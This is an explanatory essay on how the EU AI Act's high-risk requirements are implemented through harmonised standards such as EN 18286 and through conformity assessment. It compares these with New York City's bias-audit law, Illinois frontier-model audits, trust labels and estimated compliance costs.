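The EU's AI Act leaves most thresholds for others to set. Private standards bodies write much of the technical detail for high-risk systems. For most of these systems, the provider itself checks whether the system complies.

### How a harmonised standard is made

A *harmonised standard* is a European technical standard that the Commission requests to support an EU law. For AI, CEN and CENELEC, private associations of national standards bodies from 34 countries, develop these standards through their joint committee, JTC 21. The usual procedure, as Bisconti and Galisai describe it, is roughly as follows.

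1. The Commission sends a request that names the legal provisions in need of standards and sets a deadline.
2. Experts appointed by the national bodies write a draft. Their verbs have fixed meanings, so "shall" marks a requirement and "should" only a recommendation. An annex maps the draft's requirements to the articles of the law.
3. The draft goes out for public enquiry, and the national bodies collect comments.
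4. The national bodies vote on the final text.
5. The Commission assesses whether the standard does what the law and the request demand.
6. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal.

For the fifth step, the European Commission often relies on outside consultants, but for AI it has decided to use its own staff. The Commission describes the checklist they will use in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. In February 2025, about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the AI drafts and found problems with the level of detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

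A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a standard even after it has been cited. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### The presumption of conformity

Citation matters because it creates a *presumption of conformity*. If a provider follows a cited standard, authorities must assume that its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They can still show that the system breaks the law, but they have to produce the evidence. A provider that uses its own method has to defend it step by step.

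The presumption of conformity covers only the legal requirements listed in the annex that links the standard to the law. If a standard covers only logging, following it doesn't show that a system is accurate. Bisconti and Galisai warn that a vague annex weakens the presumption and makes litigation more likely, because nobody can say exactly which duties the provider has met.

Providers don't have to follow harmonised standards, but most will probably want to. A small company that sells software for ranking job applicants could spend months working out what "appropriate" accuracy means and still fail to convince an authority. Following a standard is cheaper and safer, which in practice gives the people who write standards a lot of influence over what the law requires.

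### The missed deadlines

In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission updated the request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August, which CEN and CENELEC also missed. The delay was one of the main reasons legislators postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

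To speed up the work, CEN and CENELEC agreed in October 2025 that a draft could go straight to publication after a positive vote at the enquiry stage, and they aimed to deliver the standards by the end of 2026, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. They will miss that target too, at least in part.

The table lists the main standards. It combines the July 2026 overview from Portail Qualité with the European Parliament's statement that all but one were still in development in October.

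| Subject | Article of the AI Act | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | In development |
| Data quality; bias | 10 | prEN 18284; prEN 18283 | In development |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | In development; publication planned for May 2027 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
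| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy of computer vision; cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18281; prEN 18282 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development |

JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July, but only EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity under the Act. Several of the others are technical reports without requirements.

The new dates leave providers little time. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it 94 days later, according to Digital Policy Alert. If the logging standard appears on schedule on 30 May 2027 and the Commission takes as long to cite it, providers will have the cited version about three months before the duties for hiring and credit systems begin. A provider that waits for that version before designing its logs will almost certainly be late.

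As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points providers to the Code of Practice instead, but following the Code does not create a presumption of conformity.

### What EN 18286 requires

Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a *quality management system*, meaning the policies, procedures and assigned responsibilities a company uses to control how it develops and maintains its products. EN 18286 sets out how to build one.

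The contents of the October 2025 draft give a more sober picture, though the final text may differ in places. The provider has to:

- identify the legal requirements that apply and write a strategy for meeting them;
- assign responsibilities, and supply enough resources and competent staff;
- control each stage of design and development, including verification, validation and data management;
- manage suppliers and changes to the system;
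- monitor the system after sale, report serious incidents and correct faults;
- review whether the quality system itself works.

Another clause covers environmental sustainability, which the Act's high-risk articles do not. An annex describes how to consult people whose rights the system may affect, but it is informative, so providers can comply without following it.

Many companies already hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. The Commission examined that standard and judged it unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and the purpose of its management system differ from the Act's. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, whereas the draft of EN 18286 defines quality as compliance with the Act's requirements for providers.

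That definition depends on requirements that are themselves vague. Suppose the provider of applicant-ranking software decides that finding half of all suitable applicants is "appropriate" accuracy. The provider writes a test plan, hires competent testers, records a result of 52% and reviews the figure every year. It may have followed every procedure in EN 18286 correctly, even though its software misses 48 of every 100 suitable applicants.

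Good procedures make a company more likely to fix a bad product. A company that logs complaints and must investigate them will probably discover that its software drops jobs from people's CVs, while one without this procedure may never notice. Compliance with EN 18286 is therefore useful evidence that a provider would find and fix faults, but weak evidence that few faults remain.

### Why a general standard has no error threshold

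Bisconti and Galisai object to the obvious remedy of putting a maximum error rate in the standards, because the tolerable rate varies too much between sectors. They attribute this partly to differing stakes and partly to AI usually being one component of a larger system, since the harm an error does depends on the rest of that system.

A standard that allowed a model to miss 5% of tumours would apply equally to two hospitals with very different results. In one, a radiologist independently reads every scan and catches nine in ten of the tumours the model misses, so 5 in 1,000 tumours go undetected. The other uses the model to decide which scans a radiologist sees at all, so 50 in 1,000 go undetected. Users can also make results worse, since they may learn to ignore real alarms when a tool raises many false ones.

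Bisconti and Galisai would therefore put the thresholds in separate sector profiles that use the test methods in the general standards. A profile for clinical triage, for instance, could set a minimum sensitivity (the share of ill patients the system identifies) at a stated prevalence of the disease.

The 2026 amendment moves slightly in this direction. The revised Article 40, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply jointly with the AI Act and the EU's product laws, such as those on medical devices. These standards need not contain thresholds, but they would be a natural place for them. Those product laws do not cover hiring, education or credit, so nobody has a comparable mandate to write profiles for these areas.

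### Should private bodies make these choices?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission let private organisations meet behind closed doors to write rules with legal force. It argued that large technology companies dominate this work. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings, make consultants disclose their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

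The case for disclosure rests on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission accepts both rulings but argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. By that reasoning, the Commission must now disclose EN 18286 on request but must keep drafts and minutes confidential, because disclosing them would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially.

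This is a reasonable reading of the case law, but it is an unsatisfying answer to the complaint because the experts have settled the text by the time the public has a right to read it. DIN, the German standards institute, sells the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80. Some national bodies let people read drafts online for free during the comment period, but a consumer group that wanted ten related drafts for reference could pay about €1,500.

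People outside JTC 21 can't easily check who dominates it. The Commission says it holds no documents on the experts' affiliations, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. A code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who took part in a discussion unless that person consents or is named in the official minutes. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts, which is some evidence against domination by industry. But an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients, and a count of experts doesn't show who has time to write the drafts.

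Money affects who sets the standards. The EU supports four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, trade unions and environmental groups in standardisation. The trade unions' organisation, ETUC, receives about €366,000 a year for its work on all European standards, not just those for AI. A large company could spend as much on two or three full-time engineers. Even so, these organisations have had some influence. Small Business Standards chairs the working group on quality and risk management, and ANEC, which represents consumers, says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that its experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

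The Commission defends the use of standards mainly on grounds of expertise. Since 1985, EU product law has set out essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. A parliament can't sensibly vote on how to test a neural network for robustness, and it couldn't revise the law quickly enough when methods changed. The Commission adds that standards mostly serve companies, so companies' engineers are bound to play a central part.

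As with developers' safety thresholds, this argument is convincing for test methods but not for decisions about how many errors applicants or patients should accept. The draft standards on risk management and bias leave many of those decisions to the provider. That makes the standards bodies' lack of democratic legitimacy less troubling, but providers have even less democratic legitimacy than the standards bodies do.

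The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. Her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. It concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The Ombudsman also suggested ways for the Commission to push those bodies to be more open, but she can't force it to follow them.

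Under Article 41, the Commission can instead adopt *common specifications*, which would give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. Officials who answer to elected governments and Parliament would then write the rules. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do this but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. If no sector profile for hiring or credit appears, a common specification would be a good way to set minimum requirements for those sectors.

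### Which systems need an outside assessor

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*. Under *internal control*, the provider does this itself. It checks its quality management system, compares the technical file with the Act's requirements and confirms that its development process matches the file. It then signs a declaration and applies the CE marking. Alternatively, a *notified body*, an outside organisation approved by a national authority, examines the quality system and the technical file. It can ask for further tests, and issues a certificate if it is satisfied.

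The table summarises Article 43. SpringLex and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43* both use the 2024 wording. The 2026 amendment replaced only the paragraph on regulated products.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit, emergency calls, critical infrastructure, and the other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
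| Other biometrics | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |

If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

The delay in standards therefore affects who checks AI systems as well as how. As of October 2026, the Official Journal cited no standard for accuracy, data or human oversight, so a provider of face recognition software could not choose to assess itself. Similarly, some product laws let manufacturers skip the notified body if they follow harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, however, they can do so only if standards or common specifications also cover all the AI requirements.

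Who checks a system depends more on legal tradition than on the size of the risk. Errors in software that sorts emergency calls can kill someone, yet the provider assesses the software alone unless it also counts as a medical device. Product law already had notified bodies for medical devices, but the EU would have had to create a new profession of assessors for software used in hiring or emergency calls.

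There are decent arguments for self-assessment. The provider knows the system best, an outside assessment costs money and takes time, and an authority can still investigate later. Outside assessors may also disagree with each other, as the legally trained readers in *AIReg-Bench* often did. But a provider that has spent two years on a product is unlikely to be the first to notice that it shouldn't be sold.

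A notified body has a weaker version of the same conflict of interest, since the provider chooses and pays it. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone for years while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. The company knew about inspections in advance and hid the silicone before they took place. In 2017 the Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the rules of the time to make surprise visits or test the devices.

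An experiment in India shows how much it can matter who pays the auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, the regulator's side assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories then polluted less. Judging an AI system is harder than measuring smoke, which if anything gives an AI assessor more room to please the client. The AI Act still lets providers choose any notified body.

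### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires outside audits of some hiring software. It covers tools that use machine learning or similar methods to score, classify or recommend candidates, if the result substantially assists or replaces a human decision. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then calculates the impact ratio between groups. If the tool gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a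 first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

The audit does not cover age or disability. It has no pass mark, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. Employers can sometimes rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, and the pymetrics data showed that a pooled ratio can look fine even when the ratios for individual jobs do not.

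For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The 95% without a report may not all have broken the law, because each employer decides whether its tool "substantially" assists a decision. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if its output outweighs every other criterion, overrides other conclusions or is the sole basis for the decision. The law doesn't apply to an employer that treats the score as just one factor among several. If only 80 of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, 18 reports would mean a compliance rate of 23%, and if only 20 did, the rate would be 90%. Outsiders can't tell how many did, which is why Wright and colleagues called the situation "null compliance".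 *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 16 people who worked with the law, also reported that its vague definitions left auditors, vendors and employers to decide what the law meant.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined enforcement in a December 2025 report. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received two complaints about these tools in two years. When state auditors made test complaints to the city's helpline, operators failed to route 75% of the calls correctly. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

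Two complaints in a city with millions of workers are almost no evidence that employers behave well, because an applicant who never received a notice doesn't know that software rejected her and so can't complain about it. The difference between 1 case and the auditors' 17 is more informative because both sides looked at the same companies, although the auditors' cases are only potential violations.

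An employer can also easily conclude that it is safer not to publish a poor impact ratio, since publishing it gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, while withholding it risks a modest fine from an agency that rarely checks. A better law would apply to every tool that scores applicants, whatever weight the employer says it gives the score, and would require employers to register those tools with the agency so that inspectors could find them.

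### Illinois and the most capable models

Illinois will require audits of AI developers rather than employers. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier model developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

This should avoid New York City's biggest problem, because only a few companies train such models and they are well known. The audits' effect will depend mostly on the standard auditors use. If auditors only check whether a developer followed its own safety framework, they will be testing procedures, much as assessors do under EN 18286, and a developer with a weak framework could pass easily. Auditors will also need extensive access. METR was able to criticize Anthropic's risk reports more firmly partly because it could read material that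 the company withheld from the public.

### Voluntary trust labels

Companies can also pay for a label certifying their AI. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed a representative sample of 302 in Switzerland. A label raised people's stated trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, for both low-stakes uses and high-stakes ones such as hiring. The participants judged descriptions, so they could behave differently with real products.

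Trust labels are not always reliable. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) found that websites with the privacy seal TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal was cheap and the checks were lenient, so it attracted the companies that most needed to reassure customers. Sites with a stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau were slightly more trustworthy than average.

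The usefulness of an AI label depends on how often the issuer refuses or withdraws it, so buyers should ask for that number. A label that no applicant has ever failed to get is close to worthless. Many customers will also assume that the CE marking on a high-risk system means an outside expert approved it, but for hiring or credit software the provider applies the marking itself.

### What compliance costs

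The best-known estimates date from 2021, when the Commission proposed the Act, and are based on assumptions about a draft that later changed considerably.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements for a high-risk system that costs about €170,000 to develop | €6,000–7,000 |
| Verifying that it complies | €3,000–7,500 |
| Human oversight, for the user | €5,000–8,000 a year |
| Setting up a new quality management system | €193,000–330,000 |
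| Maintaining that quality management system | €71,400 a year |

The first two items together add about 5–9% to the cost of the system, which most providers could afford. The quality management system costs far more, €550,000–687,000 over five years, and this hardly depends on how many products a company sells. A company with ten high-risk systems would pay €55,000–69,000 per system, while a start-up with one would pay the full amount, at least three times what the system cost to develop.

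Critics and supporters of the Act could therefore both quote the Commission's research. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of the Act, warned in 2021 that a small company could face costs of up to €400,000. That is roughly the highest set-up cost plus a year of maintenance, so it applies to a company without a quality system. A medical device manufacturer already has one and would only need to extend it.

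The 2026 amendment addresses this fixed cost by letting all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system, an option previously limited to the very smallest. Every provider can adapt its system to the size of its organisation, as long as it keeps the rigour and protection that the Act requires. This should help start-ups, though nobody yet knows by how much, because no provider has had to comply with the high-risk duties. Authorities could record what each of the first few hundred assessments after December 2027 cost and how many faults it found, so that they can judge whether the checks are worth the money.
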